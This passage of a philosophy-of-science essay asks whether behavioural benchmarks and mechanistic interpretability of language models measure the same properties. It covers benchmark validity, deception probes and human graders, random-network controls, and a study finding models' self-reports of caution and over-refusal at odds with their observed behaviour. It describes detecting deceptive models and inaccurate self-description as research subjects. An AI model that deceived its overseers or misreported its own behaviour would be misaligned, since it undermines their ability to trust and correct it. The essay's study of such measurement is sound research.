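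The psychologist Denny Borsboom holds that a test measures a construct only if the construct exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Freiesleben thinks this view is hard to defend for language models, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning rather than behave in ways that resemble it. Mechanistic interpretability might supply the missing evidence by finding the internal causes, but he says its results so far mostly concern narrow things such as Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge or addition. He therefore prefers Cronbach and Meehl's account, which gives a construct a meaning without requiring it to exist inside the model.

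Freiesleben's account makes the hidden-property view easier to defend but also weaker. Hacking concludes that the dots seen through both microscopes are in the cell. For Freiesleben, a grader and a probe measure the same property if their results correlate with other measurements in the same way. That may be enough to predict which models will give false answers, but removing deception by altering the part of the network responsible for it requires the property to be a cause.

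In the largest test of this kind, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Seventeen benchmarks covered four kinds of capability, such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 covered seven safety concepts, such as bias and refusal of harmful requests. The researchers grouped benchmarks intended to measure similar things. They then measured how similarly every pair of benchmarks ranked the models, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

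They set aside four benchmarks on which the models scored too similarly, and four more whose rankings seemed to depend on how models formatted their answers. On the second four, the rankings had an average correlation of only 0.25 with those from HELM, an earlier large study that prompted the models differently. On ten other benchmarks that both studies used, the average correlation was 0.74. These figures are rough because the studies had only three models in common, but a test that ranks models differently when the prompt changes is not a promising measure of any property inside the models.

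Among the remaining 48 benchmarks, capability tests converged but did not discriminate. Models that did well on one reasoning benchmark did well on others, but they did about equally well on knowledge benchmarks. Many safety tests did not converge. Correlations among benchmarks for refusal, for bias and for detecting unsafe content varied widely and were often near zero or negative. Desai and colleagues don't conclude that these benchmarks are badly made, since "bias" may cover several properties that need not correlate.

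The effect of method was large. A benchmark's results for gender bias correlated better with its own results for racial bias than with another benchmark's results for gender bias. Desai and colleagues also estimated how much sharing a concept and sharing a scoring format each help to predict the correlation between two benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension or refusal. Format had about twice the effect of concept (0.275 against 0.138). When they divided formats only by whether another language model acts as judge, sharing a format had an effect of 0.526, and sharing a concept no longer helped. These results are close to the invented pattern B.

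BBQ, a widely used bias test, shows how a test's label can misdescribe what it measures. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that is just bad at reasoning. Across the 53 models, accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. The same method can also support a label, as it did for OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests. OR-Bench fitted its own group much better than any group of capability tests.

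All 56 benchmarks are behavioural, so the study does not compare scores with internal readings. But if two behavioural tests of bias rank models in unrelated ways, a probe labelled "bias" cannot agree closely with both. Anyone trying to show that a probe and a behavioural test measure the same property therefore has to choose a behavioural test first, and for several safety concepts the result would depend on that choice.

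Another difficulty is that a probe and a benchmark might agree across many models only because both improve with scale, since large models tend to do better at nearly everything. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that standard statistical methods for extracting hidden abilities from benchmark scores often extract a stand-in for model size, and therefore builds size into the analysis explicitly. Desai and colleagues made no such correction, and say that a single general ability could account for some of the overlap between capability tests. Correlating the two measures over many conversations with one model, as in the invented matrix, removes scale as an explanation. It also avoids having to put the activations of 53 different networks on a common scale.

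### Internal readings as a kind of evaluation

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, come closest to stating the hidden-property view for neural networks. They argue that if researchers could trust interpretability, it would itself be a richer form of evaluation. In one of their examples, a network translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, which requires a gender, and writes the masculine "El doctor". The translation is acceptable, so nobody can tell from it whether the network chose the masculine because doctors are stereotypically men or because it is the default in Spanish.

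A tester could find out whether profession influences the gender a translation network chooses by examining its translations of many sentences about different professions and looking for a pattern. An interpretability researcher might find a neuron that becomes active whenever the sentence mentions a doctor and makes the network choose the masculine. The researcher could then detect the bias in a single translation, where the output alone gives no sign of it. Both would be measuring the influence of profession on gender. This example supports the view well because that property has an exact definition that doesn't mention either method.

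The researcher could also misread the neuron. Suppose that in the examples studied, every doctor was a man and every man was a doctor. The neuron might respond to doctors, in which case it indicates bias, or to men, in which case it doesn't. To tell which, the researcher needs further examples, with female doctors and men in other jobs. Lee and colleagues therefore require claims about a network's internals to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and they rate four common families of methods against these standards. None clearly meets all three. Probing does best, with a pass for reproducibility and a "maybe" for the other two. Sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that break activations into a large number of simpler features, fail on reproducibility because the features depend on the data used. In one case, a feature for refusing requests, found in chat conversations,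 did not carry over to ordinary web text. Lee and colleagues' argument is mostly about what interpretability could become.

### Whether the two methods make independent errors

Lee and colleagues note that researchers in mechanistic interpretability count a method as faithful if it picks out features with a causal link to some behaviour they already understand, and they check the link by intervening and watching the output. The faithfulness score of the GPT-2 Small circuit is an example. This routine practice is rather like adjusting one microscope until it shows the same dots as another. Nobody adjusted Skaer's fluorescence microscope in this way to match the electron microscope.

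The problem is clearest with probes. Suppose researchers train a deception probe on conversations that graders have labelled, and the graders tend to mistake confident errors for lies. The probe will learn to flag confident errors too, so it will agree with the graders on new conversations, including those where they are wrong. This is the case in the calculation above where a second flag adds nothing.

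Activations and text are very different kinds of evidence, but a probe's errors on one can still be correlated with a grader's errors on the other. Stegenga and Menon, in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, distinguish evidence that draws on different materials, assumptions or theories from evidence that is probabilistically independent. They argue that the first kind of difference, as philosophers usually understand it, is not enough to justify an argument from robustness.

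Schupbach suggests a more practical account of diversity, based on explanation. Roughly, a new method adds to the evidence when its result can rule out a rival explanation that earlier results could not. Suppose researchers train a deception probe on conversations in which they told the network to lie. A rival explanation is that the probe detects the instruction rather than the deception. More conversations of the same kind can't rule this out. A useful test would include cases where the network lied without being told to and cases where it was told to lie but didn't.

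The two methods' errors are not independent by default, but researchers can make them more independent. They can train a probe on labels taken from the facts of a situation, such as whether the network had seen the document it denied seeing, rather than on graders' judgements. They can also validate a method on one behaviour and then use it to predict another, as Wang and colleagues did with the extra mention of Mary. Agreement on cases that researchers used to build or tune one of the methods is very weak evidence that both measure the same property.

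### Trying the instruments on known cases

Allan Franklin, a philosopher and historian of physics, includes calibration among the ways experimenters justify their results. A new spectrometer should reproduce the known spectral lines of hydrogen before anyone relies on it to analyse an unknown substance. Hacking's grids tested microscopes in the same way. The manufacturer draws a large grid in ink, letters the squares, shrinks the drawing photographically and deposits metal on the result. Because people made the grid, they know in advance which letters a microscope should show.

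Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried something similar in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with about 3,500 transistors, while it ran the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Engineers know exactly how this chip works. When Jonas and Kording disabled transistors one at a time, they found some whose loss stopped only one of the games from starting. Each of these transistors does something very simple, such as contributing to an addition, that only that game happened to need, so it would be a mistake to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor". Their other analyses also found a lot of structure in the data but didn't reveal how the chip processes information.

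Removing a transistor is much like ablating an attention head. Jonas and Kording correctly observed that a game failed to start when they removed certain transistors. The mistake would have been to label those transistors by the game they stopped, and the hidden-property view needs labels of this kind. However, researchers who study networks can test a component on thousands of inputs, whereas Jonas and Kording used only three games. Wang and colleagues, for example, checked that their Name Mover Heads copy names in general.

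A calibrated instrument must also show nothing when nothing is there. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "active" spots in its brain because their standard analysis tested a great many spots without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, show that methods for studying networks can fail in a similar way. They gave 300 sentences from film reviews to an untrained version of the language model BERT, with all its weights set at random. A simple probe on its activations could still tell favourable from unfavourable reviews better than chance.

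An untrained network does not understand reviews. The probe probably succeeds because random weights scramble the words without erasing them. A review containing "awful" still produces different activations from one containing "wonderful", and the probe itself learns to tell them apart. The problem is not limited to probes. Méloux and colleagues cite other work in which sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and other causal methods also produced plausible explanations of random networks.

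Their remedy is to run the same analysis on many copies of the network with random weights and see how often a copy does as well as the trained network. With $B$ random copies, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies that score at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

The test compared the trained network with 20 random copies, so the trained network had to beat every copy for $p$ to fall below 0.05. In an experiment with 1,000 review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. The middle layers did pass when the task was to identify parts of speech, so the test can reject a bad interpretation without rejecting every interpretation.

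Méloux and colleagues rightly call this a very low bar. A probe that beats random networks has found something produced by training, but it could still be the wrong thing. A better check would use networks known to have the property, and some researchers now plant properties in networks to make this possible. This check works only if the known cases resemble the unknown ones. Deception that researchers have trained into a network may leave different traces from deception that the network picked up by itself. The sociologist Harry Collins raised the same objection to calibration in physics, where experimenters often have to use a substitute for the signal they are looking for.

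### When the readings disagree

Jacob Stegenga also objects that robustness tells scientists what to conclude when different kinds of evidence agree, but offers no rule for when they disagree, as they often do in practice. This is a serious gap for neural networks. If graders judge a model honest but a probe indicates deception, developers have to decide what to do, and a rule for interpreting agreement doesn't help them.

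Robustness is a rule only for cases where the two methods agree. It can be a good rule without covering everything, but the hidden-property view then needs another rule for the remaining cases.

Calibration can often give a reason to trust one of two conflicting results. Franklin has described how physicists settled a dispute about a heavy neutrino that some laboratories reported from 1985 onwards and others could not find. The particle would have left a small kink in the energy spectrum of certain radioactive decays. A group at Argonne National Laboratory mixed a second radioactive substance into its source to create a kink of known size, and showed that its apparatus could detect it. The group then found no kink when it used the same apparatus with the ordinary source. This did more to settle the question than counting the laboratories on each side could have. Similarly, if a deception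 probe also gives positive results on randomised networks, developers have good reason to trust the graders over the probe.

Disagreement can also be informative when researchers have measured more than one property. If graders and probes agree about confidence but not about deception, neither method is useless in general, and the problem is more likely to be the deception probe, the graders' instructions, or the concept of deception itself. Freiesleben points out that researchers cannot tell which from the data alone. When results conflict with the relations researchers expected, they can blame the test or revise those expectations, and he thinks that for language models they should usually suspect the benchmark first.

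Revising the web, however, changes what the word means. If a model's answers look honest but a probe suggests deception, researchers could decide that there are two properties, deceptive answers and deceptive processing, each measured by a different method. Sometimes that will be right, as it seems to be for bias, but it needs evidence beyond the disagreement itself, such as a difference in what each measurement predicts about the model's later behaviour. If researchers split the property every time two methods disagree, no result could count against the claim that the methods measure the same thing, and the researchers would in effect have accepted the operationist idea that each procedure defines its own concept.

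## The view that each method defines its own object

In 1927 the physicist Percy Bridgman proposed that a scientific concept is nothing more than the way scientists measure it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) quotes his best-known statement, that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". A surveyor measures the length of a field with a tape, and an astronomer calculates the distance to a star from angles and light. Bridgman held that these are two concepts and strictly need two names, although people call both length.

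He was especially suspicious of familiar words used where nobody can carry out the familiar measurement. Chang (2019), in *Notes to Operationalism*, quotes him asking what it means to say that an electron comes to rest in 10<sup>−18</sup> seconds. An interval that short gets its meaning only from the equations of electrodynamics, and physicists can test those equations only by using the times and distances that appear in them.

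Philosophers call Bridgman's doctrine operationism. If it is right, behavioural evaluations and mechanistic interpretability can study the same artefact, but not the same phenomenon or property. "Deception" would mean something different when graders score it than when a probe measures it.

### One word for several protocols

Sullivan (2009), in *The multiplicity of experimental protocols*, makes a more modest argument from neuroscience. Like Colaço, she discusses the potentiation of nerve signals. Researchers have to produce this effect before they can study it, and different laboratories use different patterns of stimulation. Sullivan noticed that one enzyme responded differently under different protocols, although the investigators claimed that each protocol produced potentiation. She concluded that the laboratories might be studying different phenomena with different mechanisms.

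Sullivan argues that using one word for the phenomena was no evidence that they were the same, though she doesn't claim that they were different. She challenges both philosophers who think neuroscience reduces memory to molecules and those, like the mechanists, who think it integrates findings from many laboratories into one explanation. Either way, somebody has to show that the findings are about the same phenomenon before combining them.

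The same problem can easily arise with language models. Two teams might study "refusal" in the same model. The first sends it 500 harmful requests and has graders mark each full answer as a refusal or not. The second uses short prompts, measures how much more likely the model is to begin with "Sorry" than with "Sure", and then patches activations to find which components affect that difference. If the model begins "Sure, I can explain why that's dangerous" and gives no harmful help, it has refused by the first team's standard and complied by the second's. The second team may have found a circuit for choosing the first word, which might have little to do with refusing.

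The teams could find out by using the same requests for both measurements and checking whether changes to the circuit also change the graders' verdicts on full answers. Sullivan's argument implies that such work is needed, whereas Bridgman's rules out a positive result in advance.

In *Understanding stability in cognitive neuroscience through Hacking's lens*, Sullivan also looks for the sources of disunity in neuroscience that relies on rodent behaviour. The same disunity exists among behavioural tests of language models.

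### Self-reports and observed behaviour

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) asked whether language models behave as they say they do. Earlier studies had used human personality tests, so a mismatch might only have meant that human traits describe language models badly. Contreras wrote 300 items about habits that language models are known to have, such as refusing too readily or adding unwanted disclaimers. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each in a new conversation.

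The answers fell into five groups, which Contreras treated as traits:

- Responsiveness means adapting to the user and engaging with the request.
- Deference means staying within the request and withholding judgement.
- Guardedness means caution, including refusal of ambiguous requests.
- Boldness means giving original, confident and opinionated answers.
- Verbosity means adding preambles, disclaimers and offers of further help.

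To measure behaviour, Contreras gave the same models 20 everyday prompts, five times each, which produced 2,500 responses. Three language models rated the responses for all five traits, though none rated a model from its own developer. A group of 151 people also rated 300 of the responses. The table gives the correlations across the 25 models.

| Trait | Self-report and human raters | Self-report and model judges | Human raters and model judges |
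|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and model judges agreed reasonably well about how the models behaved, but the models' descriptions of themselves did little to predict people's ratings. The clearest case is guardedness, which people rated more reliably than any other trait, so the models do differ visibly in how cautious they are. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it well above average.

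With only 25 models, the result for any single trait is uncertain. The 95% interval for verbosity runs from −0.18 to 0.70, so self-reports might track it well or not at all. The average across traits is more certain, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noise in the human ratings can't explain such a low average, since Contreras estimates the ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the trait.

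The self-reports were stable too. The same five traits emerged from the first 15 runs and the last 15, and each model described itself consistently. How a model describes its caution is therefore a phenomenon in Bogen and Woodward's sense, as is how cautiously it behaves, and the two seem to be different phenomena with the same name. There may be more than two, because the questionnaire's multiple-choice scenarios about the same habits ranked the models in an order unrelated to the one from its direct statements.

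This is good evidence for Sullivan's position, and it comes entirely from behavioural tests. An interpretability researcher who wants to explain "guardedness" has to say which of these regularities the circuit is supposed to produce. A description of the circuit that controls how a model answers questions about its own caution could be completely accurate and still be useless for predicting what the model will refuse.

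### Whether every procedure needs its own concept

Contreras recommends basing claims about a model's caution on ratings of its behaviour rather than on its self-reports. That is sensible advice, but a strict operationist couldn't give it. If self-reported guardedness and rated guardedness are different concepts, neither is a better measure of caution, and the low correlation between them is no more of a problem than a low correlation between people's height and income.

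Strict operationism also produces far too many concepts. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small with 15 sentence templates. On Bridgman's rule, adding a sixteenth would have changed the operations and therefore the concept. Ablating heads by setting their outputs to zero would also give a different concept of the circuit from ablating them by replacing their outputs with averages. No researcher could then make a small improvement to an experiment and say that it measured the same thing better.

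If each method defined its own object, agreement between methods would be as meaningless as disagreement. *Operationism again* gives the example of a thermometer in someone's mouth and a tape measure around their belly that both read 37. The match means nothing without some underlying concept that connects the two procedures. Even the behaviourist B. F. Skinner wrote that Bridgman's statement "cannot be taken literally", in a passage reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 28*.

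Feest gives a more useful account of the purpose of operational definitions. She studied psychologists of the 1930s and 1940s who defined their terms by experimental procedures, and argues that they meant these definitions as temporary rules for when to apply a word such as "hunger", not as statements of its whole meaning. They needed such rules to start experimenting on whatever the word referred to. A psychologist might begin by calling a rat hungry if it hasn't eaten for 24 hours, then find that some of these rats ignore food, and revise the rule. Under Bridgman's doctrine the new rule defines a different concept, but on Feest's reading the psychologist has learned something about hunger.

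On that reading, "the graders marked it as deceptive" and "the probe reads above 0.8" can both be starting definitions of deception in a language model. They may turn out to refer to the same property or to different ones. Researchers need a way to find out, and the history of temperature shows how this can be done.

### How different thermometers came to measure one temperature

Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, tells this history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Early thermometers relied on the expansion of substances such as mercury, alcohol and air, whose relative rates of expansion vary with temperature. Thermometers that agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water could therefore disagree in between, and nobody had an independent way to measure the true temperature and see which was right.

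In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault avoided the problem by asking whether thermometers of a single type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, so "the temperature according to mercury" wasn't a single quantity. Air thermometers agreed much better, even when Regnault changed the density of the air inside them. This gave him a reason to prefer air thermometers without assuming what the true temperature was, though it didn't prove that they were right.

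Mercury thermometers could not measure very high temperatures, since mercury boils at about 357 °C. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of his kilns by how much standard pieces of clay shrank in them. When he converted his scale into ordinary degrees, silver appeared to melt at about 2,600 °C, whereas the accepted figure today is 962 °C. Other investigators tried the expansion of platinum, the heat that a hot piece of metal gave to water or ice, and the expansion of air. None of these methods had been shown to be correct at such temperatures, but they roughly agreed with each other and gave much lower figures than the clay. Scientists eventually abandoned Wedgwood's scale.

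The history of temperature counts against strict operationism, because the methods came to measure one quantity and Wedgwood's method turned out to measure it badly. But it supports Sullivan's demand for proof, because people used the word "temperature" for all these procedures from the start and needed decades of comparison to justify it.

Regnault's check is easy to apply to neural networks. Some measurements already fail it, including Contreras's two types of self-report question and some of the bias benchmarks. Researchers can check probes the same way, since two deception probes trained on different conversations should flag the same new conversations.

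Physicists also gained a standard for correcting all their thermometers in the mid-nineteenth century, when William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the theory of heat engines to define temperature without reference to any particular substance. Nobody has a comparable theory of deception or belief in a neural network.

### The case for starting from behaviour

Some researchers have a different reason to doubt that interpretability tells people what they want to know. In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), the neuroscientist John Krakauer and colleagues complained that new techniques for recording and manipulating neurons had drawn attention away from what animals do. Friedman and Duede apply this criticism to language models in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (2026). They borrow an example in which someone who studies an ostrich feather in isolation would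 never discover that flight exists.

Their more detailed example concerns fish that sense objects in the dark by producing a weak electric field. When two of these fish meet, they adjust their signals to avoid jamming each other. Researchers mapped this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. They realised only after watching the fish catch prey that such broad signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produces narrow ones. They then applied narrow signals and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

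The fish research shows how much the study of mechanism can depend on careful observation of behaviour. But observing the fish led researchers to the mechanism for that same behaviour, as the mechanists would expect, so the example doesn't show that the two kinds of study have different objects. It is still a warning for circuit research, because the 15 templates used on GPT-2 Small may be like the broad signals, convenient to apply but unlike most of the ordinary text the network processes.

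Friedman and Duede's own argument concerns mental states. Researchers have tried to find beliefs in language models by looking for an internal representation that is usually accurate, coheres with other representations, works across many subjects and guides what the model writes. They usually use a probe that separates true statements from false ones. Friedman and Duede object that a state could pass all these tests and still be what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls acceptance, rather than belief. Accepting something means treating it as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. For example, a lawyer preparing a defence may accept that the client is innocent without believing it.

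Beliefs should respond to evidence but not to changes in the stakes alone, while acceptance can change with the stakes. To tell them apart, an experimenter must therefore vary the evidence and the stakes separately. A list of sentences marked true or false varies neither, so a probe trained on it could succeed by detecting either belief or acceptance.

This is a sound objection to much existing work with probes. But the weakness is in the list of sentences, and researchers could use a probe in more varied situations. Suppose a model is planning deliveries and assumes that a certain bridge is open. An experimenter could raise the cost of a late delivery without mentioning the bridge, then report that the bridge has closed without changing the cost. If the probe's reading changed with the report but not with the cost, it would be more like belief, and if it changed with the cost, it would be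 more like acceptance. Friedman and Duede say that designing a suitable dataset would be a research task in itself. That is probably true, but the task belongs to interpretability researchers as much as to behavioural testers.

Behaviour alone might not settle the matter either. If the model plans a detour once a late delivery becomes costly, it may have stopped accepting that the bridge is open, or it may have believed all along that the bridge was probably open and decided that this was no longer certain enough. The plan is the same in both cases, but an internal reading that stayed constant while the plan changed would be useful evidence for the second explanation.

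Friedman and Duede would rather study what models do across many conversations, varying the prompts, the available tools, the preceding text and the training. They cite an experiment by Jiayi Geng and colleagues, who asked models for their views on moral and political questions and also observed their choices. For instance, a model might say whether governments should ban single-use plastics and then choose between disposable and reusable cutlery. The models' stated views and choices both shifted after they debated the subject or read about it. Geng and colleagues define a "stated belief" as the model's answer when asked what it believes, an operational definition of the provisional kind Feest describes. As Friedman and Duede point out, the result stands whether or not the models have real beliefs. It is useful to know before deploying a model, but it leaves open the question about belief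 that the probes were meant to answer.

According to Friedman and Duede, the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further, arguing that findings from mechanistic interpretability are neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting mental states in a language model. They imagine a "Chomsky module" that constrains how a brain behaves without taking a direct part in its neural circuitry. Someone who studied only neurons firing would never find the module, but nobody could explain the brain's behaviour without it.

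The thought experiment is less persuasive for a neural network, where everything that affects the next-token probabilities is in the input, the weights or the computation on them. Researchers could still miss a pattern by looking at parts that are too small, but that is a reason to look at larger ones. Even if Cappelen and Dever's claim is true, it doesn't follow that the methods study separate objects. Fingerprints are evidence about who committed a burglary, even though they are neither necessary nor sufficient for identifying the burglar. Some burglars wear gloves, and innocent visitors leave prints too.

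Other advocates of behavioural research see it as complementing interpretability, not replacing it. *Position* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) describes two negotiators who win the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats. A test that scores only the discount can't distinguish them, so Cherep and colleagues want tests that vary the situation and examine the whole sequence of actions. They distinguish this work, which concentrates on how a system interacts with its environment, from interpretability, which concentrates on internal representations. If the phenomenon is an interaction, no account of the network alone can explain all of it, although a circuit could explain the network's part.

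Friedman and Duede cite Holtzman and Tan's *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) when expressing scepticism about interpretability, while Williams and colleagues cite it in support of using behaviour to discover mechanisms. The second use is closer to what Holtzman and Tan argue. They defend controlled experiments with prompts against the prejudice that rigorous claims about a model must concern its weights, and they say they don't think prompting and interpretability are at odds.

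In a shift cipher, every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues found that a language model handled shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, but did far worse with others. A model that had learned the general rule should handle any shift, so the errors are evidence about the algorithm inside the model, even though the researchers looked only at its answers. It would be hard to explain how answers alone could provide such evidence if behavioural tests and studies of mechanism had nothing in common but the model's weights.

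### Reading beliefs from mechanisms and behaviour together

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, wants researchers to use both behavioural and mechanistic evidence to work out what an AI system believes and desires. He calls these states propositional attitudes because each is an attitude, such as belief or desire, towards a proposition, such as that there will be an earthquake. It matters a great deal whether a system expects an earthquake or is trying to cause one, and researchers can't tell which from a probe that only detects the concept "earthquake".

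Chalmers traces the project back to an exchange in the 1970s between the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis. Davidson asked how an interpreter could work out a stranger's beliefs, desires and meanings from behaviour. Lewis gave the interpreter all the physical facts about the stranger, including facts about the brain. Nobody has such complete information about a person, but researchers come close with a neural network, because they can record its weights and activations and test its responses under many conditions.

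Theories of what makes an internal state represent something mostly appeal to two conditions, which Chalmers calls information and use. The information condition concerns what causes the state. For example, a neuron that fires when an edge is in view may represent edges. The use condition concerns the state's effects, especially on behaviour. Many philosophers think neither condition is enough on its own.

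Researchers trained probes on the activations of a network that had learned the board game Othello, to read which pieces were on which squares. A successful probe shows only that the activations contain this information. To test whether the network also uses it, the researchers altered the activations to turn a black piece on one square into a white one, and the network's moves then suited the altered board. The claim that the network represents a black piece on that square rests on both the internal reading and the moves, so it would be arbitrary to assign the claim to interpretability or behavioural evaluation alone.

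Chalmers's examples also give Friedman and Duede some support. In one experiment, researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but when given the words "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". This second prompt showed that the researchers had changed something narrower than a belief about where the tower is. Chalmers accepts that current methods are fragile in this way. He adds that probes need examples whose truth researchers already know, and that nobody has shown how to extend probes from beliefs to goals.

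The remaining disagreement is about what would settle whether a model has a particular belief. Two networks could give the same outputs in every possible situation but compute them differently. An interpreter restricted to behaviour, like Davidson's, has no grounds for attributing different beliefs to them. Lewis's interpreter might, because internal facts also count. If Davidson's restriction is right, interpretability can tell researchers about beliefs only indirectly, by helping them predict what a network would do in situations they haven't tried. That would still be valuable, since no one can test every situation. The internal reading and the behavioural test would also still be evidence about the same belief.

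## The view that both methods build idealised models of one network

In philosophy of science, an idealisation is a deliberate distortion that makes a model more useful. Emily Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, gives the example of the official London Underground map, which draws winding tunnels as neat lines. (She is not the Sullivan who wrote about potentiation.) An engineer's survey of the tunnels would look very different, though both represent the same railway.

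The fourth view treats both a test score and a circuit as partial and distorted models of one network. Its requirements are weaker than those of the other views that find a common object, because the circuit doesn't have to explain the behaviour that the test measured, and the two methods don't have to measure a shared property. These requirements may be too weak. A bad map of London and a good map of Paris both differ from London, so the view's defenders need a way to tell a distorted model of a network from a model of something else.

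### Why scientists distort their models

Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) sorts idealisations by why scientists make them and whether they plan to remove them later. In Galilean idealisation, scientists distort a model because the accurate version is too hard to work with, as when a physics student ignores air resistance. They expect to remove the distortion as their methods improve.

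In minimalist idealisation, scientists keep only the factors that make a difference to the phenomenon. The ideal gas law, for example, treats the particles of a gas as if they never interacted. They do interact, but at low pressure and high temperature this hardly affects how pressure, volume and temperature are related. A physicist who could include the interactions would still have a reason to leave them out, because the simpler law shows that they don't matter.

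In multiple-models idealisation, scientists keep several models with incompatible assumptions because no single model does everything they want. Weather forecasters, for example, often get better predictions from several models than from their best one.

Both ways of studying networks involve all three kinds.

| Kind of idealisation | In behavioural evaluation | In mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|---|
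| Galilean | Test short questions because long conversations are expensive to grade | Hold attention fixed because nobody has a good way to trace it yet |
| Minimalist | Use templates in which only names and places vary | Delete the parts that have little influence on the answer |
| Multiple-models | Use an average to rank networks and an error analysis to diagnose them | Use one account for the attention heads and another for the MLPs |

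A score can be called a model, even though it looks more like a measurement, because people use it to represent what a network is disposed to do. For example, a network might add correctly except that it never carries from the ones column. On the 10,000 sums that add two numbers from 0 to 99, it would get 55% right, because 45 of the 100 possible pairs of final digits add up to ten or more. Someone who reports only the score represents this network as a weighted coin that lands on "right" 55% of the time. The coin is a good model for predicting the score on another thousand random sums, but a poor model of what happens with 36 + 59, which this network always gets wrong.

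A circuit keeps much more detail, but about only a small part of the network.

Ronald Giere's *Scientific Perspectivism* (2006) compares scientific models and instruments with colour vision. People with three kinds of colour receptor and people with two see the same apple differently, and neither view is uniquely correct. Giere concludes that scientists can claim only that the world is roughly a certain way according to a given model or instrument. On this view, it could be true both that a network adds reliably according to a behavioural test and that it combines two rough estimates according to a circuit model.

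However, this view would become operationism again if adding "according to" to a claim meant that no other claim could count against it. Michela Massimi has argued that a claim made from one perspective must also hold up when people assess it from others. In *Perspectival Realism* (2022), she compares models to an architect's blueprints, which let people with different expertise work out together what is possible. By this standard, a circuit should help a tester predict errors, as the GPT-2 Small circuit did, and a pattern of errors should help a circuit researcher decide where to look.

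### A substitute network that people can read

Some interpretability researchers train a second network to imitate parts of the first and use it as their idealised model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method of this kind from Anthropic. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model the company released in October 2024.

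Neurons are poor units for an explanation because most respond to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis, called superposition, is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, and so spread each concept over many neurons. The researchers therefore look for "features" instead, which are far more numerous than neurons but sparse, meaning only a few are active at a time. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as the word "digital" or a request for a sport.

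While a sparse autoencoder finds features in a set of activations, a transcoder imitates a step of computation. It receives what goes into an MLP and tries to produce what comes out. In the cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues use, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the imitated MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the activations of that layer's features are

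$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell)$$

where JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise turns it into zero. The imitation of the MLP's output adds up contributions from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Training adjusts both sets of weights to bring $\hat{y}^\ell$ close to the real output $y^\ell$, with a penalty for active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of them active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. The largest for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active, and an error of about 11.5%.

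Putting the transcoder in place of all the MLPs gives a replacement model. It keeps the original attention heads and can run on any text, but its small errors accumulate from layer to layer. To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore build a more accurate version, called a local replacement model. They run the original network on the prompt, record how far each imitation misses, and add the difference back as a fixed error term:

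$$y^\ell = \hat{y}^\ell + e^\ell$$

They also freeze the factors that the network uses to rescale its activations, and the attention patterns, so that each head moves information between the same positions and in the same proportions as in the original run. The local replacement model then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. This match is not evidence that the features are right, because the error terms would produce it even with bad features. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that the match holds only for the given input, because the errors are specific to it.

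Freezing these parts makes the direct effect of one feature on another a simple product. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and a connection of weight $w_{s \to t}$ to feature $t$, its contribution is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

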